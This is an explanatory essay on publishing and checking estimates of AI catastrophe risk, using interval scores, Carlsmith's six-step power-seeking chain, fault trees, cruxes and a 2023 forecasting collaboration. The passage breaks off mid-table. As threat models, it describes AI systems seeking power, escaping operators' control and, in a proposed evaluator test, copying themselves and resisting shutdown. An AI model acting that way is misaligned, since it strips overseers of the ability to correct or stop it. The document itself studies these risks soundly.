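Some philosophers, including James Joyce, think that a person with thin evidence shouldn't have a single probability. If Ines's credence is exactly 10%, she should pay $9.99 for a ticket worth $100 in the event of catastrophe and refuse to pay $10.01. Nothing she knows about AI justifies such a sharp boundary, and she can't explain why she chose 10% rather than 9% or 11%. She could say that she averaged several models of the future, but then she would have to justify the weights she gave them. On this view, her credence should be as unspecific as her evidence, so it should be the set of all the probabilities that the evidence allows, with none of them preferred. Philosophers call such a set an imprecise credence.

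Unlike low resilience, an imprecise credence affects a single bet. If Ines's credence ranges from 5% to 25%, she will buy the $100 ticket for less than $5 and sell it for more than $25, but between those prices she has no settled view. Likewise, she would support a safety measure that is worth taking at any probability above 2% and reject one that needs a probability of 40%, but her credence doesn't settle whether to support one with a threshold of 10%.

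The philosopher Adam Elga objected that someone who holds a range of probabilities can pass up free money. Suppose her range for some event runs from 10% to 80%. A bet that loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't looks bad at 80%, so she may refuse it. The reverse bet, which wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, looks bad at 10%, so she may refuse that too. If she had taken both, she would have gained $5 whatever happened. Defenders reply that she should treat the two bets as a package. That secures the $5, but then whether she should take the second bet depends on what she did about the first.

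An imprecise credence gives outsiders the least to check. The Brier score can grade a single probability, but no accepted scoring rule does the same for a set of them, and a range of 5% to 25% is consistent with the catastrophe either happening or not. Critics can only compare the range with the speaker's decisions. If Ines holds such a credence, she should say so, and say which measures it leads her to support and which it leaves her undecided about.

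### Forecasting her own later estimate

A range that expresses low resilience can be scored within a few years if Ines states it as a forecast of what she will think later. She could add this to the sentence she has already published:

> I give a 90% chance that on 31 December 2028 my estimate for the same event will be between 5% and 25%, a 5% chance that it will be higher, and a 5% chance that it will be lower.

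Statisticians grade such a forecast with the interval score. For a 90% range, the score is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range. Lower scores are better. Ines's range is 20 points wide, so she scores 20 if her estimate at the end of 2028 falls anywhere inside it. If her estimate is 30%, 5 points above the top of her range, she scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120.

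| Range given in 2026 | Score if the 2028 estimate is 10% | Score if it is 15% | Score if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% to 11% | 2 | 82 | 382 |
| 5% to 25% | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The penalty multiplier is 20 because that gives Ines the best expected score when she reports her true 90% range. If she raises the top of her range by one point, she adds 1 to her score for certain and takes 20 off it if the outcome lies beyond the new top. This improves her expected score only if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance of that, and the same reasoning applies at the bottom. Her best range therefore leaves a 5% chance on each side. For other confidence levels, the multiplier is 2 divided by the chance of a miss, so an 80% range has a multiplier of 10.

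A single score is little evidence of how well a researcher judges her own uncertainty. But if 50 researchers published 90% ranges and judged their uncertainty well, about 45 of their later estimates should fall inside those ranges. If only 30 did, the group would have been far too sure of its numbers.

This method is weak because Ines controls the outcome. If her real estimate at the end of 2028 is 30%, she can announce 25% and score 20 instead of 120. She can also avoid thinking about the subject for two years, so that her figure doesn't change and her range looks cautious.

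She can reduce both problems by agreeing now to redo the estimate from scratch, and by having somebody else collect it before she looks at her old range. Or she can forecast a number that she doesn't control, such as the median that a particular panel of superforecasters will give for the same event in 2028. Lewis suggests a version of this, a range for a superforecaster median. This second forecast tests how well she predicts other people's opinions, which is not quite the same as knowing how firm her own is, so she would do well to publish both.

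### Whether a range costs the speaker trust

People may leave out a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make others trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 participants and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

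In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number. Others saw the number with either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 around an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed, or a sentence saying that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Trust in the number averaged 4.52 when it appeared alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the number alone and the number with a range was too small to distinguish from chance. Unlike the range, the sentence also slightly lowered trust in the writers of the report.

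In the second experiment, participants thought the number about equally uncertain whether the width of the range was halved or doubled. This is a problem for anyone relying on the width to show how unsure they are. The third experiment compared ways of reporting a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a very wide range of 17,000 to 215,000. Giving the range next to the central figure did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but giving the range alone did. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

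A fourth experiment used figures on migration, a more divisive subject, and found that people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty. Combining all four experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while a verbal warning reduced it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. On the BBC site, readers who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was less certain but did not trust it less.

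*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 10,519 people about Covid-19 statistics and found that giving a range may slightly lower trust in the number but does not affect trust in its source. Earlier studies were less reassuring. In those that *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews, ranges suggested honesty and competence to between 25% and 49% of participants, but dishonesty and incompetence to between 8% and 20%.

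These experiments mostly concerned measured quantities, such as unemployment. Ines's range reflects the limits of her judgment rather than those of a survey, and readers may be less forgiving of that. Still, the results give her no reason to hide the range, and some reason to put the 10% beside it and to use figures instead of words like "very uncertain".

### Ranges that cannot be wrong, and ranges cut down to one end

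A forecaster who says that the risk is "somewhere between 0.1% and 90%" has protected herself against almost any later embarrassment. The interval score, which penalizes wide ranges, would give her a penalty of at least 89.9 points, but only if she says what the range forecasts and how confident she is in it. Forecasters who want to avoid blame usually say neither. A wide range can still be honest and useful. A range of 1% to 50% is enough to justify a measure worth taking at a risk of 0.2%, though it can't settle whether to take one that is worthwhile only at 20% or more. Someone who can't rule out any probability would do better to say so, as some experts did in a Nordic survey by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

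That survey also shows how a range can be reduced to its upper end when others report it. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper asked 50 researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. The highest estimates, 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors in Gothenburg. The article's web address gives this as an 80% risk. The article doesn't make clear whether each professor gave that range or whether one said 60% and another 80%. If their estimates differed, the address may attribute to all three a figure that only one of them gave.

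Editors can also drop the upper end of a range. The Los Angeles Times headline *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) left out "more than" from Hubinger's estimate. Amodei's range lets a campaigner quote 25% and a sceptic quote 10%, both accurately.

Ines can't stop people from misquoting her range, but she can make it easier to spot when they do. If she always gives the 10% first and says that the range forecasts her own estimate in 2028, then a headline saying she sees "up to a 25% risk" is plainly a misquotation. She thinks there is only a 5% chance that her 2028 estimate will be above 25%.

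## Publishing the estimate as a chain of conditional steps

Ines's range shows how firmly she holds her 10% estimate, but not how she reached it. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% cannot see which of her beliefs to dispute. She can help by publishing a decomposition, which splits the estimate into steps and gives each step a probability conditional on the steps before it.

Decompositions rely on the chain rule of probability. The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first happens, times the chance of the third if the first two happen, and so on. With a vertical bar for "given", the rule for three events is:

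P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose a traveller's train has a 30% chance of running late. If it does, he has a 50% chance of missing his ferry, and if he misses the ferry he has an 80% chance of spending the night in the port. The chance that all three happen is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12%. This calculation uses his chance of missing the ferry when the train is late. If he misses the ferry on only 16% of all days and uses that figure instead, he gets less than 4%.

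### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) asks how likely it is that AI systems will permanently take control from humanity by 2070, and splits that event into six steps. Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, using models of the world accurate enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal might try to take it. Carlsmith's event differs from Ines's because it includes takeovers in which few people die and allows another twenty years.

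| Step, assuming all the steps above it | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
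| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. His figure for incentives is 80% rather than higher because collections of specialised tools might do most jobs without any system that plans. He gives 40% to the difficulty of building safe systems. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any conditions it might meet, but developers need only one that behaves well in the conditions it will actually meet. Testing, regulation and the fear of lawsuits should also discourage companies from deploying doubtful systems.

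At the next step, he gives only a 40% chance that the problem grows until humans lose control. He expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. He also points out that $1 trillion, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of a loss of human control.

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that skips one of the steps. He left out other dangers, such as people misusing AI. He got about 1% with low figures at every step and about 40% with high figures. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

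Carlsmith also tried a chain of three steps, dropping the one about incentives and merging the last three. He gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to the difficulty of building safe systems, and 20% to a catastrophe if both held. The product, 4.6%, should be at least as large as the 5.1% from six steps, because any catastrophe that satisfies all six also satisfies the three. He treats differences this small as noise, which is reasonable when both totals round to 5%. Readers can find the inconsistency only because he published both versions.

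### What readers can do with a published chain

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares called the report clear and well-reasoned. Soares, who later wrote a book about AI extinction with Yudkowsky, nevertheless put the risk above 77%. He gave probabilities for almost the same three steps as the shorter chain, so we can see where he and Carlsmith disagree.

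| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Catastrophe follows | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

The timing of advanced AI accounts for very little of the gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's 85% for feasibility and changed nothing else, his total would rise from 4.6% to 6%. If he adopted only Soares's 95% for the last step, it would rise to 22%. Soares expects governments and companies to respond incompetently, even to clear warnings, and doubts that there will be many accidents large enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Carlsmith expects a good number of warnings.

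Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, later had some of them review the report and forecast its premises, and released a spreadsheet of each forecaster's figures. Unlike a single total, such as the 0.38% from the 2022 tournament, separate forecasts for the premises can show whether superforecasters doubt that advanced AI will arrive, that it will be hard to control, or that it could defeat humanity.

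Researchers can also use the steps to organise evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, for example that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test some of those claims with experiments today, but not the overall 5% estimate.

People with low estimates have published chains too. One blogger started from a list of eleven possible reasons not to expect doom, drawn up by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI doom. The blogger assigned each a probability, such as 15% that AI better than humans at all significant mental tasks won't arrive by 2040 and 50% that the most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe, and reached a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters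 think humanity will probably be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments act as if they think so too, which gave 2.76%.

The blogger finds the arguments for doom fairly strong, and his estimate is 30.63% before three discounts cut it to 2.76%. Anyone who saw only the final figure would think he found the arguments weak. His working also contains a mistake. He calls the discounts Bayes factors but multiplies the probability by them, whereas a Bayes factor multiplies the odds. A probability of 30.63% means odds of 0.44 to 1, and multiplying those odds by all three discounts gives about 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%.

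A reader of the post dropped the claim about timing, changed one of the other probabilities, ignored what would happen after people solved alignment, and got about 30% for doom at any date. That is close to the blogger's figure before the discounts, two of which the reader had criticised. So the elevenfold gap between their totals comes mostly from disagreement about how much weight to give the opinions of superforecasters and AI developers, and only slightly from disagreement about AI.

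Another reader replaced the single figures with ranges and got 1.2% to 2.9% before any discounts. But that calculation includes both the blogger's 50% for whether AI will try to conquer the universe and the three smaller claims he built it from, so it counts the same doubts twice. It also treats a danger that remains after people solve alignment as a step that doom requires. Both errors are easy to spot because the reader listed every factor.

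The second low estimate comes from a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gives a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that present training methods won't make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods then fail too, a 40% chance that people don't shut the project down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI is then able to kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods have almost no chance of working. If the reviewer raised his probability that those methods fail to 100%, his estimate would rise only to 8.6%, so they would still have to persuade him about better methods and near misses.

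The reviewer's 2.6% also covers only catastrophe from AI acting in ways its makers did not intend. He puts the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. Quoting the 2.6% as his probability of AI catastrophe would therefore leave out most of the risk he estimates.

When a person publishes only a total, outsiders have to guess at the steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability into up to four components and picks values that combine to roughly match well-known people's totals. For the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gives 70%, it uses 95%, 80%, 80% and 80%, which combine to 73%. Many other sets of values would match his total equally well, so these don't show what he believes about each component.

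### Whether splitting an estimate biases it

Carlsmith himself lists three ways a long chain can mislead. First, people may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, she gives a 90% chance that systems escape control and a 70% chance that an escape becomes a disaster. If it is easy, she gives 10% to each. Averaging each step over both cases gives a 50% chance of escape and a 40% chance that an escape becomes a disaster, which multiply to 20%. But an escape would be strong evidence that control is hard, so the chance of disaster after an escape is 64%, and the correct total is 32%.

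Second, the total depends on how many steps the author lists. People are reluctant to say 99%, so each extra step lowers the total. Fourteen steps at 95% each come to only 49%, even if every step is practically certain. Yudkowsky calls driving a probability down this way the multiple-stage fallacy. Small differences in the estimates for each step also compound in the total.

| Probability at each of six steps | Total |
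|---|---|
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 70% | 11.8% |
| 80% | 26.2% |
| 90% | 53.1% |

Few people could explain why they chose 60% rather than 70% for a step about the 2040s, yet using 70% instead of 60% for each of five steps more than doubles the total.

The third problem is that a catastrophe may happen even if some of the steps are false. This is Soares's main objection to such chains. He thinks most possible futures end in ruin and that survival requires many things to go right. If survival needed six things and each had a 60% chance, humanity would have a 4.7% chance of surviving, and the risk of catastrophe would be about 95%. If the six steps led to catastrophe instead, the same arithmetic would put the risk at 4.7%.

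*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the related argument that Carlsmith's steps should address how the world might reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid a catastrophe. A world that reaches 2070 unharmed but has no lasting way to control its AI systems counts as a success in Carlsmith's chain.

Listing many routes to disaster can also bias an estimate, this time upwards. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. People tend to give a higher total when they judge heart disease, cancer and other natural causes of death one by one than when they judge "natural causes" as a whole. Someone who lists eight ways AI might kill a tenth of humanity, and gives each a 1% chance because she can't rule it out, arrives at 8% without learning anything. The longer list may remind her of a real danger she had forgotten,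 so a higher total is not always a mistake.

Another objection is that the concepts in these chains are too loose to support several steps of reasoning, which one critic gives as a reason to distrust estimates as high as 80% by 2070. Carlsmith's premises include phrases such as "strong incentives" and "much harder", and two people may give different probabilities only because they read the phrases differently. A concept may also fit the future badly. If systems were far better than people at science but much worse at planning, for instance, it would be unclear whether his first step had come true. Carlsmith concedes that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market. He also suspects that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, and that his friends and colleagues worry about AI far more than most people do.

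He replies to the objections about bias that estimating the total directly can also be biased, because some events really do need many things to happen and a direct estimate may overlook that. This seems right, and it applies to Soares's argument too. Whether doom or survival needs more coincidences is a question about the world, which the layout of the calculation can't settle. The two men's figures for the last step show how much they disagree about it. The objection about loose concepts also applies to a direct estimate, which uses the same concepts without displaying them, but it is a reason to keep chains short and word their steps carefully.

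### Ines's chain

Ines decides on three steps that lead to the event in her published sentence, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050.

1. By the end of 2045, someone deploys AI systems that outperform the best humans at most kinds of work. She gives this 70%.
2. If that happens, some of these systems act against their operators' wishes on a large scale before the end of 2050, and the operators fail to regain control within a month. She gives this 40%.
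3. If both of those happen, the systems cause the catastrophe by the deadline. She gives this 30%.

The product is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 8.4%. She adds 1.6% for catastrophes that don't follow this path, for a total of 10%. In those catastrophes, people might kill on that scale with weapons they could not have made without AI, or the systems responsible might be less capable than those in the first step or arrive after 2045.

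She can then change one figure at a time and leave the others alone.

| Figure changed | Ines's value | Total with a lower value | Total with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI by 2045 | 70% | 7.6% (at 50%) | 12.4% (at 90%) |
| Loss of control | 40% | 5.8% (at 20%) | 14.2% (at 60%) |
| Mass deaths after loss of control | 30% | 4.4% (at 10%) | 15.6% (at 50%) |
| Other routes | 1.6% | 8.9% (at 0.5%) | 13.4% (at 5%) |

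The final estimate is most sensitive to the 30% for mass deaths. Raising any step by ten points raises the final estimate by ten points times the product of the other two steps, which is 1.2 points for advanced AI, 2.1 for loss of control and 2.8 for mass deaths. A critic with time for only one argument should therefore address whether systems that escaped control would kill on that scale, and Ines should put more effort into that question than into predicting when advanced AI will arrive.

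The total is 1.5% with all four figures at their lower values and 32% with all four at their higher values. Both extremes are unlikely if her errors are unrelated, but the errors may be related. Anything that convinced her that AI is harder to control than she thought would probably raise her figures for both the second and third steps. No single change in the table raises the total to 25%, the top of her published range. Raising the three steps to 90%, 50% and 50% would bring it within a point of that.

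Before she publishes, she should check that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. For the third step, she could imagine reading in 2044 that some of the world's most capable AI systems have been out of control for a month, and then ask how likely mass deaths are. If her answer is well above 30%, she based her original estimate on the world as it is now.

She should also check her 1.6% allowance for other routes. By her figures, the chain has a 91.6% chance of breaking somewhere, so the allowance implies about a 1.7% chance of catastrophe by another route if the chain breaks. The 1.7% is easier to think about, because she can picture a 2050 in which nobody lost control of a powerful AI system and ask whether somebody might have used one to make a plague.

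Last, she should compare the total with a direct estimate. She announced 10% before she wrote the steps, and they add up to exactly 10%, so a critic may suspect that she chose the 1.6% to make up the difference. The blogger with the 2.76% estimate had the same problem. He had believed beforehand that the figure was between 1% and 5%, and he warned readers to be suspicious of a long calculation that confirmed it. A commenter guessed that he might have picked different discounts if the earlier steps had come out differently.

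Ines can't undo the order in which she did things, but in a few months a colleague can ask her for the probability of each step again, out of order and without showing her the total. She can then publish the product even if it doesn't match her direct estimate, because a mismatch would be more useful to her critics than a perfect fit. If the product comes to 4% or 20%, either the steps or her direct estimate must be wrong, and she should say which she trusts more.

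### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have long used event trees and fault trees to represent more than one route to a disaster. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a coolant leak in a reactor, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the failures that could produce it, with gates showing how those failures combine. At an AND gate, all the failures must happen, so their conditional probabilities multiply, as in Ines's chain. At an OR gate, any one is enough. For two independent failures with chances *a* and *b*, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use both kinds of tree on a large scale.

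OR gates partly answer Soares's complaint, because they let a modeller include as many routes to disaster as she thinks there are. In Ines's fault tree, the three steps would meet at an AND gate, and the result would join the other routes at an OR gate. She defined the other routes as catastrophes that don't follow the chain, so no catastrophe falls under both, and she can add their probabilities, 8.4% and 1.6%.

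*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to apply such methods to AI. One approach models particular scenarios, such as a cyberattack. The modellers use past incidents to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they strike, how likely each stage of an attack is to succeed and how much damage follows. They then ask experts how AI would change each figure, given its scores on tests of hacking ability. They draw thousands of random values from the experts' ranges instead of multiplying single numbers, which produces a range for the expected yearly damage and shows which stage holds attackers back most. The other approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that influence it. A network can represent the kind of dependence that raised the estimate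 from 20% to 32% in the example of the forecaster unsure about control, and modellers can update it as evidence arrives.

These models multiply the probabilities of steps, unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees, which are used to identify early indicators. They also stop well short of Ines's event. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some kinds of loss of control. Modellers of cyberattacks can use a shared public catalogue of attackers' methods, but no equivalent exists for loss of control.

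Modellers have not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which risk, so two groups that study the same scenario may produce results that are hard to compare. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every dependence soon becomes impractical, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten inputs form 45. Extra detail can also make a model look more accurate than it is, and some of the participants doubted that it was worth adding with so little data. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other.

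A tree includes only the routes that somebody thought of, so many of these models may give only a lower limit on the risk. That is good enough for ranking safety measures, but a regulator who wants to show that a risk is below some threshold needs an upper limit. The workshop's participants favoured building several models on different assumptions. Agreement between the models could give people more confidence in the result, and differences would show which assumptions mattered. But the models could also agree because they all leave out the same scenarios.

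Because there are no past catastrophes to check a whole model against, Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of it. For example, researchers in some trials measure how much better novice hackers do with an AI system than without one, and modellers could compare the result with what their model assumed. Similar experiments might be possible for some of the stages that lead up to Ines's second step. Her total depends most on her third step, which concerns what happens after powerful systems have escaped control, and no one could safely test that by experiment.

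## Saying in advance what evidence would change the estimate

Researchers can test whether AI systems are able to escape control, though nobody can safely test what the systems would do afterward. The results of those tests ought to affect Ines's 10% estimate. If she says beforehand how much they would change it, outsiders can check later whether she revised it as she said she would.

Promises of this kind are usually too loose to check. "I would change my mind if AI systems started acting on their own" sets no date, names nobody to decide whether it has happened, and leaves open whether the speaker would move from 10% to 11% or to 60%. Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's estimate of a larger question. Ines could turn the loose promise into a crux like this:

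> I give a 30% chance that, by 31 December 2028, METR or the UK AI Security Institute will publish a realistic test in which an AI system, without human help, obtained computing power, copied itself onto it, and still had a copy running a week after a team began trying to shut it down. If this happens, my estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe will rise from 10% to 17%. If it doesn't, my estimate will fall to 7%.

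METR is a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could do catastrophic harm, and the AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government.

### How the four numbers fit together

Ines can't choose the 10%, 30%, 17% and 7% independently. Imagine 1,000 possible futures, in 100 of which the catastrophe happens by 2050.

| | Crux happens by the end of 2028 | Crux doesn't happen | All futures |
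|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 51 | 49 | 100 |
| No catastrophe | 249 | 651 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If the test result appears, Ines knows she is in one of the 300 futures in the first column, and 51 of those, or 17%, end in catastrophe. If it doesn't appear, 49 of the remaining 700 do, which is 7%. Putting the two groups back together gives her original estimate:

0.3 × 17% + 0.7 × 7% = 5.1% + 4.9% = 10%

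A forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. If her estimate is 10% and that average is higher, she already has a reason to raise it.

If a yes would raise her estimate, a no must lower it. Her estimate has a 30% chance of rising seven points and a 70% chance of falling three, so the two balance. If she had said that a yes would take her to 17% and a no would leave her at 10%, the average would be 12.1%, not her current 10%, and at least one of her figures would have to change.

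The table also shows how strong she thinks the evidence is. The test result appears in 51 of the 100 futures with a catastrophe (51%) and in 249 of the 900 without one (27.7%). The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, about 1.84. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, she multiplies her current odds of catastrophe, 10 to 90 or 0.111, by this ratio. That gives odds of 0.205, which is a probability of 17%. If the test result does not appear, the likelihood ratio is 49% divided by 72.3%, or 0.68, and her probability falls to 7%.

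A likelihood ratio of 1.8 is fairly weak evidence. To go from 10% to 50%, Ines would need a single result nine times as likely in a future with a catastrophe as in one without. A critic who thinks a successful escape test is much stronger evidence than this can now ask why she expects that result in more than a quarter of futures without a catastrophe.

By the end of 2028 Ines will also have learned other things, so the range she published for that date, 5% to 25%, is wider than the gap between 7% and 17%. If the test result appears and she announces 12%, she hasn't necessarily broken her word, but she should tell her readers what else lowered her estimate.

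### When it makes sense to expect more worry

Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* applies the averaging rule to a pattern he had noticed in himself and others. When a company releases a better AI model, people who had not been worried become much more worried, even though they had expected better models.

It can be reasonable to predict which way new evidence will move an estimate. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should also be 99% sure that opening the newspaper will make her more confident. The small chance of a large fall in her confidence balances the large chance of a tiny rise. Similarly, Ines is 70% sure that resolving her crux will lower her estimate.

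The rule does limit the chance that an estimate will rise a lot. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should see at most a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 10%. If she saw a 20% chance, her average future estimate would be at least 0.2 × 10% = 2%, twice her current one, even if it fell to zero in every other future. In general, the chance that an estimate will ever grow *x*-fold is at most 1 in *x*. Ines should therefore see at most a 50% chance that hers will ever reach 20%.

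This limit is very demanding for people with tiny estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad has suggested 0.00002%, or one in five million, though he now thinks that figure is too high and doubts that estimating the risk makes sense at all. Carlsmith points out that anyone who holds that estimate can assign at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. The limit also applies to people nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% can assign at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

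The same arithmetic applies to people who are waiting for the argument for AI catastrophe to become respectable. Suppose a sceptic's estimate is below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument, and he says that such a paper would raise it above 1%. If he thinks there is even a 10% chance of one appearing, that possibility alone adds more than 0.1% to his expected future estimate, so his present estimate is too low.

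Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can still reasonably expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after the first mile will tell you. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You have an 80% chance of passing the one-mile point without seeing a sign, which would raise your chance of dying to 10%. You have a 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would lower it to zero. The average of these two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals your current 8%.

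Ines is in a similar position. If someone deploys the highly capable AI systems in her first step, the probabilities of her other two steps multiply to 12%, and her allowance for other routes could bring the total to about 14%. So she should expect her estimate to rise by a few points as such systems arrive, then fall if years pass without disaster. Their arrival alone can't justify a jump to 40%, so if she makes one, either she has learned something else or she didn't believe her figures for the later steps.

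The waterfall example works because the traveller can't tell a big waterfall from a small one until she is close. If she could hear the roar from a mile away, she would start learning its size sooner. People who think AI catastrophe unlikely should usually expect the evidence to reassure them over time. If they expect to get steadily more worried anyway, they need a reason to think the reassuring evidence will come late.

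Carlsmith found this fault in his own figures. His 2021 report gave a 65% chance that people could build the relevant systems and a 5% chance of catastrophe overall, which implied about an 8% chance of catastrophe if they could build them. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would justify, and he concluded that 5% was too low.

Expecting to be frightened later is not always a reason to raise an estimate today. Someone with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash far more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate beforehand. The averaging rule applies only to later estimates that a person expects to form by reasoning well from the evidence. Carlsmith trusts his future self because that person will know more, so he accepts that he must also trust a future self who turns out to be less afraid.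 He adds that someone who said 0.1% last year and believes 10% now should admit the mistake rather than stay at 0.1% for consistency.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree in advance what evidence would move each side. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI or other specialists, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

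Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and met in pairs by video every two weeks to discuss and summarise each other's views. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour on each of four. One of the four was about economic growth by 2070, and the others had deadlines around 2030.

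Both groups' estimates changed little. The median worried participant began with a 25% chance that AI would cause extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 and ended with 20%. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring, and only some of the other three cited anything from the discussions. In a closing survey, both sides could summarise the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

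Participant 21, a sceptic who began at 0.000001%, applied the averaging rule to their own forecast. They saw about a 50% chance that they would change it within seven years, and any change would almost certainly be upwards. They concluded that the forecast was too low and raised it tenfold. They later raised it again, to 0.0001%, but admitted that there was little logic behind that change.

For each crux, participants gave the probability of a yes and their estimate of catastrophe after a yes. The researchers then used the averaging rule to calculate the estimate after a no. This also revealed impossible answers. If someone gives catastrophe a 1% chance, a yes a 10% chance and catastrophe after a yes a 50% chance, the chance of a yes followed by catastrophe is already 5%, so the estimate after a no would have to be negative. The researchers asked for revisions, then dropped the six of 647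 sets of answers that were still impossible, along with seven that implied exactly 0% or 100%.

### What each camp was waiting for

The cruxes that mattered most to one side mostly didn't matter to the other. The table gives the medians for six cruxes. Each median was calculated separately, so the figures in a row need not satisfy the averaging rule.

| Question, to resolve by about 2030 | Worried: chance of yes | Worried: estimate after yes, after no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: estimate after yes, after no |
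|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25%, 22.8% | 1% | 1%, 0.10% |
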